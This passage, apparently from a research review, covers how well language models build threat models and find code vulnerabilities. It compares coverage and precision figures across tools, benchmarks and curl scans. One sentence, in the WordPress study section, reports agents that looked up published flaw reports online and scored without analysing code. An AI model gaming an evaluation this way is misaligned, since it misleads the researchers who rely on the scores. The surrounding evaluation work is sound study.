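Finifter took about 26 hours to read some 21,000 lines. At that pace, one person would need almost 3,000 hours to read the 2.4 million non-comment lines of Java and JavaScript in OpenMRS. Elder and colleagues ruled out reading all the code by hand for this reason. A language model can process that much code, but its results can't be compared with expert reading, which has a baseline only for small systems. The human baseline for large systems is static analysis with people checking the warnings.

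### What tabletop exercises can and cannot find

Tabletop exercises test people's plans. In the format described in NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006), a facilitator presents the scenario and participants talk through their roles, how they would coordinate and who would make which decisions. The guide has separate categories for exercises in which staff carry out their duties in a simulated setting and for tests of whether a system works.

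A penetration test would probably miss a gap in those plans, such as a weekend shift with no authority to take a page offline. But participants in a tabletop exercise have to assume a lot about the technology. If the office-supplies company's security team says its monitoring would catch someone downloading thousands of invoices, the discussion continues as if that were true.

Red teams are authorised groups that test such assumptions by imitating an attacker on an organisation's real network, often without warning most of the staff. CISA's 2023 advisory, *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks*, describes an exercise at a large critical infrastructure organisation whose security CISA considered mature. The team gained lasting access and moved between the organisation's sites, and the defenders did not detect it even when it tried to provoke a response.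 An extra login check kept the team out of one sensitive system.

In another assessment, which CISA published in November 2024, the red team got in through a web shell, a hidden remote-control page, left behind by an outside firm after an earlier security test. The organisation's defenders noticed some of the early activity but did not act on it quickly enough. CISA also reported that the organisation's leaders had given low priority to a weakness their own security staff had identified, because they misjudged how likely and how damaging an attack would be. A good tabletop exercise might have exposed that kind of decision, but it would not have found the web shell, because no design document would have mentioned it.

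No public study appears to compare the results of a tabletop exercise and a hands-on test at the same organisation. CISA's advisories describe individual cases chosen for their lessons, so they can't be used to estimate how often a tabletop exercise would miss what a red team finds.

### What to expect from a desk reviewer

The human results suggest that even a good desk reviewer's list of flaws will only partly overlap with a live tester's. A penetration tester's report is therefore an incomplete standard for scoring a language model, like any other list of known flaws, including the expert lists used to grade model-written threat models.

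The exact overlap in these studies depends heavily on how people count and match flaws, so it is a poor guide to what a language model will achieve, and the reasons for the misses are more useful. The absent audit records, like the invoice page's missing check, are omissions that a model might notice by considering what the software is for, so it could do better than the static tools did at finding them.

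Reading the code and documents more skillfully would not help find flaws that depend on facts outside them. For example, server settings may differ between installations, and a forgotten web shell may exist on only one machine. A model could suggest checking for such things, and it could find some of them if given the configuration files. Without those files, both models and human reviewers have to guess how the system is deployed.

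## Do threat models written by language models cover the flaws a system really has?

Threat models are hard to score because they list possible problems, and almost any problem is possible. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) note in *ThreMoLIA* that the field has no agreed benchmark for judging them. Researchers have therefore compared threat models written by language models with planted flaws, experts' lists, industry checklists or other language models' opinions. The scores range from nearly perfect to poor, and much of the spread probably comes from the choice of comparison.

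### From a diagram to a list of threats

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (such as users), processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. Analysts traditionally apply STRIDE with a table that assigns threat types to each kind. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, reproduces this table. All six threat types apply to processes, two apply to external entities (spoofing and repudiation, which means denying an action afterwards), and three each apply to data flows and data stores. The analyst writes one line for every combination of element and applicable threat type.

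The office-supplies company's diagram has one customer, one web application, one invoice database and four data flows: a request and a reply between the customer and the application, and another pair between the application and the database. The table produces 2 lines for the customer, 6 for the application, 3 for the database and 12 for the data flows, which makes 23. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real company's system that turns customers' emails into market reports. Its diagram has 2 external entities, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows, for which the table would give 166 lines.

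Rule-based software can fill in such a table, but it produces lines like "User can be spoofed", without the method of attack. Verreydt and colleagues contrast this with a threat written by a language model for a login that uses face recognition, where an attacker fools the camera with a good photograph or video of the user. The language model has connected a general type of threat to what this system does.

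Jedrzejewski and colleagues published the design of ThreMoLIA, the tool that Adamov and colleagues tested. In that design, the software collects requirements, design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models in a database and converts each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When someone asks for a threat model, the software retrieves the documents whose vectors are closest to the request. These can include catalogues of known attacks as well as facts about the system. The software then combines the retrieved material with standing instructions, the user's request and the diagram in one prompt, and the language model writes the threats.

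A quality check then confirms that the output has the requested format and tests whether outputs change sensibly when the input changes. One rule might be that adding a component to the diagram should not remove the threats to other components. The user gets a score for the threat model and can refine the request. The version tested in 2026 also uses a language model to remove hallucinated threats. These checks can catch, for example, a threat to a component that doesn't exist.

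### Seventy known flaws in two practice applications

Adamov and colleagues ran ThreMoLIA with OpenAI's GPT-5 on two applications built with deliberate flaws. AzureGoat combines a flawed web application with a misconfigured Microsoft cloud setup, and the team scored the threat models for it against 7 known flaws. VulnBank is a mock bank with an AI customer-support assistant and 63 known flaws. The team gave ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool the same diagrams and used the list of flaws only for scoring. On VulnBank, the team also tested two more configurations of ThreMoLIA with extra project documentation.

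| Application | Tool and input | Known flaws covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA, diagrams only | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagrams only | 46 of 63 | 73% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some documentation | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, both documentation results merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |
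| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 56% |

On AzureGoat, Microsoft's tool missed three flaws: the insecure direct object reference, one that lets an attacker inject scripts into pages, and one that lets an attacker make the server send requests. On VulnBank, it covered every flaw in session management and in code that runs in the browser, but none of the 10 in the AI assistant. Those 10 account for a large part of the gap between Microsoft's tool and the merged ThreMoLIA result. On the other 53 flaws, the tool covered 66% and the merged result covered 91%.

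Adamov and colleagues report combined coverage of 65 of 70 flaws (93%) for ThreMoLIA and 39 of 70 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. The 93% relies on the merged result and on documentation that Microsoft's tool did not receive. With diagrams alone, ThreMoLIA covered 53 of 70 (76%). Its lead is still clear, but it shrinks from 37 percentage points to 20. The team also ran each ThreMoLIA configuration three times and aggregated the results, but ran Microsoft's tool only once.

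The merged score shows how much a single list can leave out. If merging simply combined the lists, the two configurations with documentation both covered 48 of the flaws, while 6 were covered only with less documentation and 4 only with more, so the extra documents added some threats and lost others. A team that ran the tool once could not have known which flaws another run would have covered.

### What the coverage figure leaves out

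Coverage is a form of recall, so it does not penalise false alarms. A tool can therefore raise its coverage just by listing more threats, and a developer cannot tell from the coverage figure how many of the listed threats are real flaws. Adamov and colleagues defend the lack of a penalty by arguing that a threat with no matching flaw can still be valid, because the number of possible valid threats is unlimited. This is reasonable when the aim is to plan defences.

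Precision figures for threat models are rare. The blog post *threat modeling with llms* reports 14% precision and 43% recall for STRIDE-GPT, an open-source tool that uses language models. The post is by the makers of a competing system, which includes human verification and scored 46% precision and 86% recall. All the post's recall figures for general threats are multiples of one seventh, so the reference list probably had only seven such threats, which is far too few to rank the tools.

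The expert who matched threats to flaws also let one broad threat cover several flaws. For the office-supplies company, "a customer might read another customer's records" would cover the missing check on both the invoice page and the delivery-note page, though the programmer would still have to find both. This leniency matters more because the researchers were scoring a tool they had built.

A repaired version of each application would have been a useful control. If the makers of VulnBank fixed every flaw in the code without changing the architecture, the diagrams would stay the same. ThreMoLIA would then have no basis for writing a different list, yet all 58 matches would describe flaws that no longer exist. The list is therefore a reason to check for these flaws, but not evidence that the system has them.

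Both applications are public, so GPT-5's training data may have included them and their flaws. The team renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise the architecture. A general list of threats is also unusually likely to cover their flaws, because their makers chose well-known kinds for people to practise on. The perfect score on AzureGoat is weak evidence of good coverage, because even if its seven flaws were a random sample, the score would be compatible with a true coverage rate as low as 59%.

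### Comparisons with lists written by people

Language models did much worse in a comparison with human threat modelers. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, used six tools to generate 56 threat models for two systems involving biometric authentication. They built four baselines representing novices and experts. The generated threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. How users prompted the tools mattered about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability.

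This doesn't directly contradict the results on AzureGoat and VulnBank. An expert may list a subtle threat that no planted flaw represents, or omit a practice application's textbook flaws as too obvious to discuss. Mollaeefar and colleagues also matched threats differently, using software that compares the meaning of sentences. The software can process many lists but can miss a threat that two people describe differently. An expert looking for any relevant threat will usually find more matches.

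The human lists are incomplete as well. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study that concluded that analysts using STRIDE are relatively slow and tend to miss threats.

Verreydt and colleagues looked at whether the threats were useful, and some of their examples show that a long list can be of little help. ChatGPT warned of attackers repeatedly trying different face data and recommended limiting the number of attempts, which is standard advice for almost any login. One of the threats STRIDE-GPT listed was an instruction to log all authentication attempts, which is a defence. The researchers suggest that a useful description should identify the design flaw and propose a fix, explain why the threat matters, and be specific to the system, but a broad threat can raise coverage without doing any of these.

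*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 designs for Amazon's cloud, reports much higher scores. Pairs of security engineers wrote the reference threat models. The language models read infrastructure code, which specifies the cloud services to set up, and in some tests they also read code that draws the architecture diagram. The researchers measured recall separately for three frameworks that classify threats: STRIDE, the OWASP list of ten web risks, and MITRE ATT&CK, a much larger catalogue of attackers' techniques. The results below are from tests with both kinds of code and no worked examples.

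| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | MITRE ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 89% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 88% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 70% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 42% | 19% |

The scores fall as the number of categories rises. If a match depends mainly on the category, as this pattern suggests, a list with something under all six STRIDE headings would score close to 100% even if its threats were vague. High ATT&CK scores are harder to get by chance, but a model also loses credit there if it describes the right threat and gives it the wrong code. The models could therefore have found a much larger or smaller share of the engineers' threats than any of these figures suggest. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

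The diagram code helped a little in most cases. It raised GPT-4.1's recall from 95% to 97% on STRIDE and from 82% to 88% on OWASP, though the model's ATT&CK score fell from 44% to 43%. Worked examples had less predictable effects. With the diagram code included, three examples raised GPT-4o's STRIDE score from 66% to 84% but cut the score of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, from 58% to 20%.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tested whether a model finds threats that people missed. The researchers first catalogued threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for payments that involve AI agents. They then ran STRIDE-GPT once on each of five ways to deploy the protocol, which produced 124 threat scenarios. A language model matched every scenario to at least one entry in the catalogue.

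So STRIDE-GPT added nothing new, at least if the model that did the matching was right. This may be because the catalogue was thorough, or because its entries were broad enough to match almost any scenario. The researchers acknowledge that they gave the tool the same definitions they had used for the catalogue, which may have increased the agreement. The experiment is mild evidence that one more automated run adds little for a team that has already done careful work, but it doesn't cover teams that start with nothing.

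### Putting a known threat in the right category

Two studies of 5G mobile networks tested a narrower skill. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2025), five models received the names of six known threats and had to choose which of the six STRIDE categories applied to each. They didn't have to find any threats themselves. The researchers ran the test with and without worked examples and internet search.

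Almost all the answers classified eavesdropping on a link inside the network only as information disclosure. The published standard adds spoofing and tampering, because an attacker who can read the traffic may then be able to forge or alter it. Missing these later consequences is a serious weakness in a threat model, since a designer might encrypt the traffic without considering whether someone could change it.

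Other errors are more debatable. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the network component that registers phones and manages their connections. Every model classified this as spoofing, but the reference answer was information disclosure because the researchers considered the threat from the phone user's point of view. Both answers seem sensible. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy accept that their classification may not be the only correct one, so accuracy scores measure agreement with their interpretation as well as skill.

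Their follow-up, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), tested eight models in 52 configurations, again on six threats. Some models had extra training on telecommunications or security texts, but this did not consistently help. Larger models generally did better, but not by enough for the researchers to consider them reliable. Some answers included categories that don't exist in STRIDE, and others gave a label that contradicted the model's explanation.

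The follow-up tested relatively small open models, so its results don't show what the leading models of 2026 can do. They are still a useful warning for companies that may use models of this size because they can't send confidential designs to an outside provider. Six threats are too few to calculate a precise error rate from either study.

### Can people tell a good threat from a bad one?

Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed an experiment to test whether a language model's advice helps people decide which threats on a list deserve attention. Participants receive a list of threats, half of them realistic and half bogus, for two common programming tasks. One group has a data-flow diagram, another has a language model to consult, a third has both and a fourth has neither. Mbaka and Tuma expected that people who trusted the model's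 first answer would accept more bogus threats.

The researchers published their study plan in advance as a registered report, together with a pilot on 41 master's students. They intended to recruit practitioners next, but no final results from practitioners appear to be public. The plan also specified GPT-3.5 Turbo, so even a completed study would provide little evidence about advice from current models.

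One of Mbaka and Tuma's examples shows how hard it is to call a threat bogus from a description alone. The threat is that an outsider without privileges could submit code to a GitHub repository. They classify it as bogus because owners can set rules that protect the repository. But an owner may not have switched those rules on, so nobody can know the right answer unless the scenario specifies whether they are on.

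A related experiment by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, studied diagrams without model advice and had 98 participants. In their review of this line of research, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues report that written descriptions of the system and its threats are sometimes more useful than diagrams for judging whether an analysis is complete. But a reviewer checking a model-written threat model may be relying on descriptions written by the same model.

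Long threat models are harder to review. Adam Shostack, who wrote a widely used textbook on threat modeling, describes his company's course on threat modeling with chatbots in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*. One student entered the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. Some participants received more than 50 pages, and nobody wanted to review them. One participant who did review the output said, "Before this course, I would have accepted this as a good threat model!"

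*LLM Threat Modeling Is Fun*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, also reports that course participants enjoyed producing threat models with a chatbot and did not want to stop and evaluate them. These observations come from a teacher whose company sells the course, not from a controlled study. But they are consistent with the VulnBank experiment, in which the same tool covered different flaws when given different inputs.

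Readers can miss gaps in a long, plausible list of threats because they have nothing to compare it with. If the office-supplies company receives a list of 44 threats about passwords, encryption and overloaded servers, it looks thorough, and nothing in it shows that a threat about customers changing the invoice number is missing. The 20-threat version might have included that threat, but a manager who saw only the longer list would probably feel safer.

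In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack reviews a threat model that Claude wrote for a small program. He considers it bad, but just credible enough to convince a non-expert. It mixes up the things worth protecting, the ways to attack them and the consequences, so a developer would have trouble using it or working out what a better one would include. But Claude's answer also named specific problems in the code, including passwords stored in plain text and a database query open to SQL injection, and Shostack doesn't dispute them. His example is evidence that the threat model was poorly organised, but it gives only a reason to suspect that it missed flaws.

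### Compared with no threat model at all

Shostack is sceptical that chatbots will produce decent threat models soon. But in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, he argues that a model-written threat model might improve a product's security when the alternative is untrained people doing the work or nobody doing it. He cares most about whether the finished product becomes more secure.

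*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys showing that organisations either skip threat modeling or reserve it for their most critical systems. For a team that would otherwise have no threat model, 76% coverage of well-known flaws could be a large gain, even if an expert would do better. None of the studies above measured how many extra flaws such a team fixes because of the model's list, which is the most relevant measure in this case.

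Whether a mediocre list is better than none depends on how the team uses it. If developers check each threat against the code, the worst it can do is waste their time. But the company may end up worse off than with no list if a manager treats it as a completed security review and cancels a penetration test. Confident writing, which Shostack himself worries about, makes this more likely in the teams that have the most to gain, because they have no one who can judge the output.

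Shostack also doubts that good benchmark scores carry over to real work. When people answer exam questions correctly, we assume they understand the subject. He cites research suggesting that language models can give right answers while misunderstanding the concept in ways no person would, and he thinks this may apply to threat modeling. A model that covers 58 of VulnBank's 63 flaws might therefore miss something on an unusual system that any human with the same score would notice. His argument is a reason to be cautious about the coverage figures, but he doesn't offer a test of it, and he admits that his intuition would not have predicted what language models can already do.

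The Norwegian energy company Equinor takes a firmer position in its developer guidance, *AI-Assisted Threat Modeling*. It advises against generating threat models with AI, arguing that their value comes from a team thinking through its own system together. It recommends that the team write its own threat model and then ask an AI to challenge it. This would avoid some of the false reassurance, since the team would have its own list to compare with the model's. But it requires time and people that Shostack's hypothetical team doesn't have.

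### Has anyone checked these threats on a production system?

No public study appears to have used a penetration test to check a threat model that a language model wrote for a production system. The closest studies each lack part of this setup.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a real company's system, but they compared three published threat modeling methods and didn't examine whether a language model could do the modeling alone. They checked the results against OWASP's list of ten risks for applications that use language models, and asked seven members of the development team for their opinions. The methods gave limited support for risks from outside suppliers and for security problems that involve people. These are gaps relative to a checklist, and they may not correspond to flaws in the company's system.

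Leo and colleagues, all at Amazon Web Services, ran their tool on the source code of seven sample applications. It produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models, with some expert review, rated the quality of the threats, attack plans and proposed defences at 0.63 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Penetration testing was explicitly outside the tool's scope, and a good panel rating means that other models rated the threat as sensible. Munshi and colleagues deployed their cloud designs in a test environment, but only to check that the designs worked.

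The experiment on AzureGoat and VulnBank uses the strongest standard of the group because it scores threats against flaws that exist in the applications. But both are practice applications already known to be vulnerable. Adamov and colleagues next plan to apply their method to telecommunications systems with the equipment maker Ericsson. A production system has no complete list of flaws to score against. Testers would have to search the system without seeing the model's threats, then test each of those threats. They would still miss some flaws, as the human comparisons on health-record software showed.

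## How often is a model right when it reads code and reports a flaw?

A model gets far more information from source code than from a diagram, but many of its reports are still wrong. The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who compared two general coding agents with nine other tools. In live C and C++ projects, 9% of one agent's warnings were wrong, compared with 74% of the other's.

### Eleven tools on known flaws and live code

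The general agents were Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five specialised tools used a language model for some steps of a fixed analysis procedure. The other four (CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer) were traditional static analysis tools.

Each tool first searched software with known flaws of the types it could handle. There were 265 such flaws, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. The C and C++ flaws were memory errors, such as memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. The Java flaws included ways to inject commands or reach files outside the intended folder, and files that the program opened and never closed. The agents were told which type to look for. The study didn't include missing access checks like the one on the invoice page, so it doesn't show how well these tools find them.

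The second test used 24 live projects and modules, including parts of Linux, the text editor Vim and the build server Jenkins. Li and colleagues measured only the share of warnings that were wrong. They used up to 300 warnings from each tool on each project, 6,442 in total. The table shows both agents, one traditional tool and two of the specialised ones.

| Tool | Known C/C++ flaws found | Known Java flaws found | Wrong warnings, live C/C++ | Wrong warnings, live Java |
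|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 of 110 (60%) | 99 of 155 (64%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 (59%) | 127 of 155 (82%) | 40 of 54 (74%) | 63 of 77 (82%) |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 (14%) | 22 of 155 (14%) | 86% | 77% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 2 of 110 (2%) | not applicable | 95% | not applicable |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | not applicable | 33 of 105 (31%) | not applicable | 79% |

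Claude Code found more of the known flaws overall than Codex but did worse on live code, where 28 of its 131 warnings were right, compared with 35 of Codex's 44. At the study's prices, each real flaw found there cost about $3.70 in model fees with Codex and $8.30 with Claude Code. Each tool ran only once, so the difference between 28 and 35 real flaws could be chance, but the difference between 103 and 9 false alarms is much too large to be.

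Codex also judged which warnings, including its own, were right. In a human check of a sample of these verdicts, 94% were correct. But Codex reached them by inspecting the code, so a warning it judged right may still describe a flaw that no attacker could exploit.

The error rates for live C and C++ code are also less precise than they look. Codex gave only 22 warnings, so its true rate could be from about 1% to 29%. Claude Code's rate depends heavily on one project, the multimedia software gpac, which accounts for 11 of its 14 correct warnings. In the other eight projects and modules, only 3 of its 39 warnings were right.

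RepoAudit and Codex used the same model, but RepoAudit found 2 of the C and C++ flaws and Codex found 66. RepoAudit asks the model to describe paths through the code in a set format, then applies fixed rules to the answers. The descriptions were often incomplete, or the next step could not read them. Giving the specialised tools a newer model hardly improved their recall. A score therefore measures the whole setup, and it can badly understate what the model could do.

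On the known flaws in C and C++, precision was 41% for Codex and 27% for Claude Code. These figures may be too low, because a real flaw missing from the list counts as a false alarm. *vEcho* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found 37 publicly known vulnerabilities missing from the labels of CWE-Bench-Java, which supplied 105 of the Java flaws in the larger study.

### Why the agents miss flaws

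To find a memory leak, a reader has to know which functions reserve memory. Large projects often have their own, with names a newcomer wouldn't think to search for. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, a function reserves memory for a message by calling `nlmsg_new`, then returns early without releasing it. Both agents searched the source for functions that might matter, but neither found `nlmsg_new`.

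Li and colleagues found that Codex missed 44 C and C++ flaws and Claude Code missed 45. They traced 40 of each agent's misses to its failure to recognise a relevant function or to examine where the code used it. The missed flaws also tended to be in larger files.

The researchers then repeated the search for 50 known memory leaks, this time giving the tools a complete list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory.

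| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34 of 50 (68%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Claude Code | 40 of 50 (80%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| CodeQL | 3 of 50 (6%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 of 50 (0%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

The list removed 11 of Codex's 16 misses and 8 of Claude Code's 10. This suggests that the agents could reason about most of these leaks but had failed to find the relevant information in the source code. A development team could reduce such misses by supplying a list for its own project, although a real list would rarely be complete.

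The experiment probably overstates the benefit a little. Each setup ran once, and on a second attempt the agents might have found some of the leaks they had missed, even without help. The published results also give only recall, so they don't show whether the list caused extra false alarms. The result may not carry over to other types of flaw. For the invoice page, a list of the functions that check permissions would help a model notice that a check is missing, but the model would still have to work out that an invoice has an owner.

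Some misses were errors of reasoning. In the image-processing program ImageMagick, a function reserves memory for compressed pixels at line 2770 of one file and releases it at line 2831. Under certain conditions, however, the function returns zero at line 2785, so it never reaches the release and the memory stays reserved. Claude Code found the release but misjudged whether the program would reach it, and concluded that the code was safe. A list of functions would probably not have helped, because the agent had already found the release.

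### Why harmless code looks flawed

Li and colleagues also classified the causes of 5,896 false alarms. The most common cause, at 63%, was misreading the role of something in the code, such as treating a harmless function call as dangerous. Another 15% came from ignoring what happens in other functions, and 9% from overlooking a safeguard such as a check or a release of memory.

These shares reflect the tools that raised the most false alarms more than they reflect the agents. An older version of IRIS, running GPT-4, produced almost a third of the false alarms. Of Claude Code's 103 false alarms, 42% involved a misread role, 19% missing context from other functions, 18% an overlooked safeguard, and 15% a path through the code that the program could never take. Codex had only nine false alarms, too few for a meaningful breakdown.

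The order of classification also favours the first cause, because each false alarm received only one label and the researchers checked for a misread role before anything else. If a model misread a function's role and also ignored its caller, the false alarm would count only as a misreading. Codex did most of the labelling here too, and people agreed with 88% of the 425 labels they checked.

Missing context caused one of Claude Code's false alarms. A function allocates memory for part of a larger structure and can then fail without freeing it, so anyone reading only that function would reasonably suspect a leak. But the function that called it responds to the failure by freeing the whole structure, including that memory.

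Relying on a code path that can't occur is a more basic mistake. Vim has two functions with the same name for removing a scrollbar, one for Windows and one for the operating system Haiku. A model analysed two consecutive calls and assumed that the first used the Haiku version and the second used the Windows version, but no working copy of Vim includes both.

Li and colleagues suggest that Codex was more accurate because it investigated more before reporting. It used its search and inspection tools 32 times per warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code. This is weak evidence, because Claude Code used its tools almost twice as often in total (2,702 times against 1,415), and its figure per warning is lower only because it raised three times as many warnings. Codex may instead have been more selective about what it reported, which would fit the numbers at least as well.

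### A manual review of 445 reports

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) gives a much lower success rate for older models. The company, which sells code-scanning products, had the two agents search 11 open-source Python web applications with more than 800,000 lines of code. Its researchers reviewed all 445 reports by hand and tested most of them on running software.

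Claude Code, then running Sonnet 4, was right in 46 of 330 reports (14%). Codex, running o4-mini, was right in 21 of 115 (18%). Semgrep calls the shares of wrong reports, 86% and 82%, "false positive rates", but they are false discovery rates.

Claude Code's reports were most often correct for insecure direct object references, the flaw in the invoice page. Of 59 such reports, 13 were correct (22%). Ten of the 13 were in a single application, where every such report was correct. In the other applications, only 3 of 49 were correct. Semgrep's researchers say that many of these reports looked correct at first and that they had to test most of them to be sure. This is a reason to be careful with any precision figure based on reading alone, at least for missing access checks.

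Claude Code did worst on SQL injection, with 2 of 38 reports correct. To judge such a report, a reader has to trace a user's input through several functions and files and check whether any of them sanitizes it. Many of the false reports recommended making a database query safer when it was already safe. A developer who followed that advice would usually lose only time, but some of the agents' proposed fixes to browser code broke that code.

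The test may have encouraged false alarms. The agents received instructions stating that each application had several flaws of the type in question, whether or not it did. This may have led agents to keep reporting flaws until they had several.

### Do newer models do better?

Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), published a year later, gives quite different figures for newer models. Of the flaws that Claude Opus 4.8 reported, 71% were real, compared with 69% for GPT-5.5. But the models found only 13% and 9% of the known flaws, respectively. Semgrep's own product, which also uses Opus 4.8, had about the same precision and found 44%.

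Semgrep has an interest in this result, and its researchers compiled the list of flaws used for scoring. Its explanation is still plausible because it agrees with the independent experiment on memory leaks. Semgrep's product first uses static analysis to list the places in the code worth examining, then gives them to the model one at a time. The company says a model searching alone misses up to 90% of the places where requests enter an application.

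The rise from 14–18% precision to about 70% is probably partly due to real progress, but it also reflects better instructions and a different set of applications. Semgrep says improving the instructions alone roughly doubled the models' recall.

Recall varies even more between studies. The same kind of unaided search found about a tenth of the flaws in Semgrep's study, 60–80% of the known flaws in the larger study, and 69% of the private flaws at Airbnb. This may be partly because a list of every flaw researchers could find in an application includes many obscure ones, while public databases contain flaws that somebody has already reported. The models may also have seen some of the public flaws in training.

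An academic study, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026), found results between these extremes. Six models examined four plugins for the website software WordPress, each with one recently published flaw that the researchers had confirmed they could exploit. Each model examined every plugin three times with each of five sets of instructions, for a total of 60 attempts per model.

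Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 63% of its attempts, GPT-5.4 in 47%, and MiniMax M2.5, which anyone can download, in 48%. Instructions that named the type of flaw generally worked better than open-ended ones. Four flaws are too few to rank the models reliably. The models reported more than 1,600 findings, but Neef and colleagues checked them only for the known flaws, so the study does not measure precision.

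None of the six models found the flaw in one plugin, Responsive Lightbox, in any of 90 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, succeeded 84% of the time on the other three plugins, which brought its average across all four to 63%. Running the scan again would help with those three flaws but probably not with the one in Responsive Lightbox, which these models seem unable to find.

In the preliminary tests, some agents searched the internet and found the published reports of the flaws, so they could get a good score without analysing any code. The researchers then told the agents not to go online.

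### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

Maintainers can judge reported flaws more strictly than outside reviewers because they know what their software is meant to guarantee. Daniel Stenberg founded the data-transfer program curl. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan of curl's roughly 176,000 lines of code by Claude Mythos Preview, which someone with access to the model ran for the project.

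The resulting report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", where "confirmed" meant only that the model had checked its own findings. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns programmers about, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug.

The scan of curl appears to have relied on reading the code. According to the methodology note that Stenberg reproduces, the model read files in parallel and then rechecked every suspected flaw against the source code. The note doesn't mention any attempt to run curl, so this case is closer to analysis by reading alone than Anthropic's own tests of Mythos were.

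One of the five reported vulnerabilities was real, but five is too few to estimate an error rate, and curl is an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. The same report listed about 20 bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false alarms among them. The model was good at finding bugs but much worse at judging which ones affected security.

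Later events suggest Mythos also missed many vulnerabilities. By late May, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and by November it had confirmed 81 for the year. Stenberg doesn't say how many of them were in the code that Mythos scanned, but programmers are unlikely to have introduced all the later ones after the scan.

In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five (11%) as vulnerabilities, classified 36 as ordinary bugs, and judged three not to be bugs. The remaining report was backwards, and its recommended change would have created the flaw it described. The reports came with inputs that reproduced the problems, so the service had done more than read the code.

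The service was right 91% of the time if any bug counts, but only 11% if the bug has to be a vulnerability. A maintainer who wants to fix every bug would use the first figure, and one who has to publish a security notice for each vulnerability would use the second. The 11% is hard to compare with the result in May because the curl team had recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

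### Does the same scan give the same answer twice?

Language models often report different flaws each time they examine the same code, whereas traditional static analysis normally gives the same warnings. When Semgrep ran the same search three times on one application, it got 3 findings, then 6, then 11, with only partial overlap. This variation causes trouble because many systems that track security problems treat a flaw as fixed if it disappears from the latest scan.

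*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) measured more carefully how Claude's findings vary between runs. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells a competing static analysis tool, and they used that tool's 44 findings in ten small JavaScript applications as the reference. Five configurations of Claude examined each application five times. When a configuration reported something on Snyk's list, it did so in all five runs in 134 of 158 cases (85%). Of the 161 other findings, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in only one.

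The scoring exaggerates this contrast. A finding matched Snyk's list if it was the right type of flaw, even if Claude pointed to a different place in the code. Among the other findings, the same flaw reported on a different line counted as new, so some of the 80 one-off findings may be repeats.

Consistency also doesn't prove that a finding is right. In one application, all 25 runs reported SQL injection in a function that looks as if it queries a database. The function only prints the text and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection flaw that wasn't on Snyk's list. Tal and colleagues think this one is probably real and their own product missed it.

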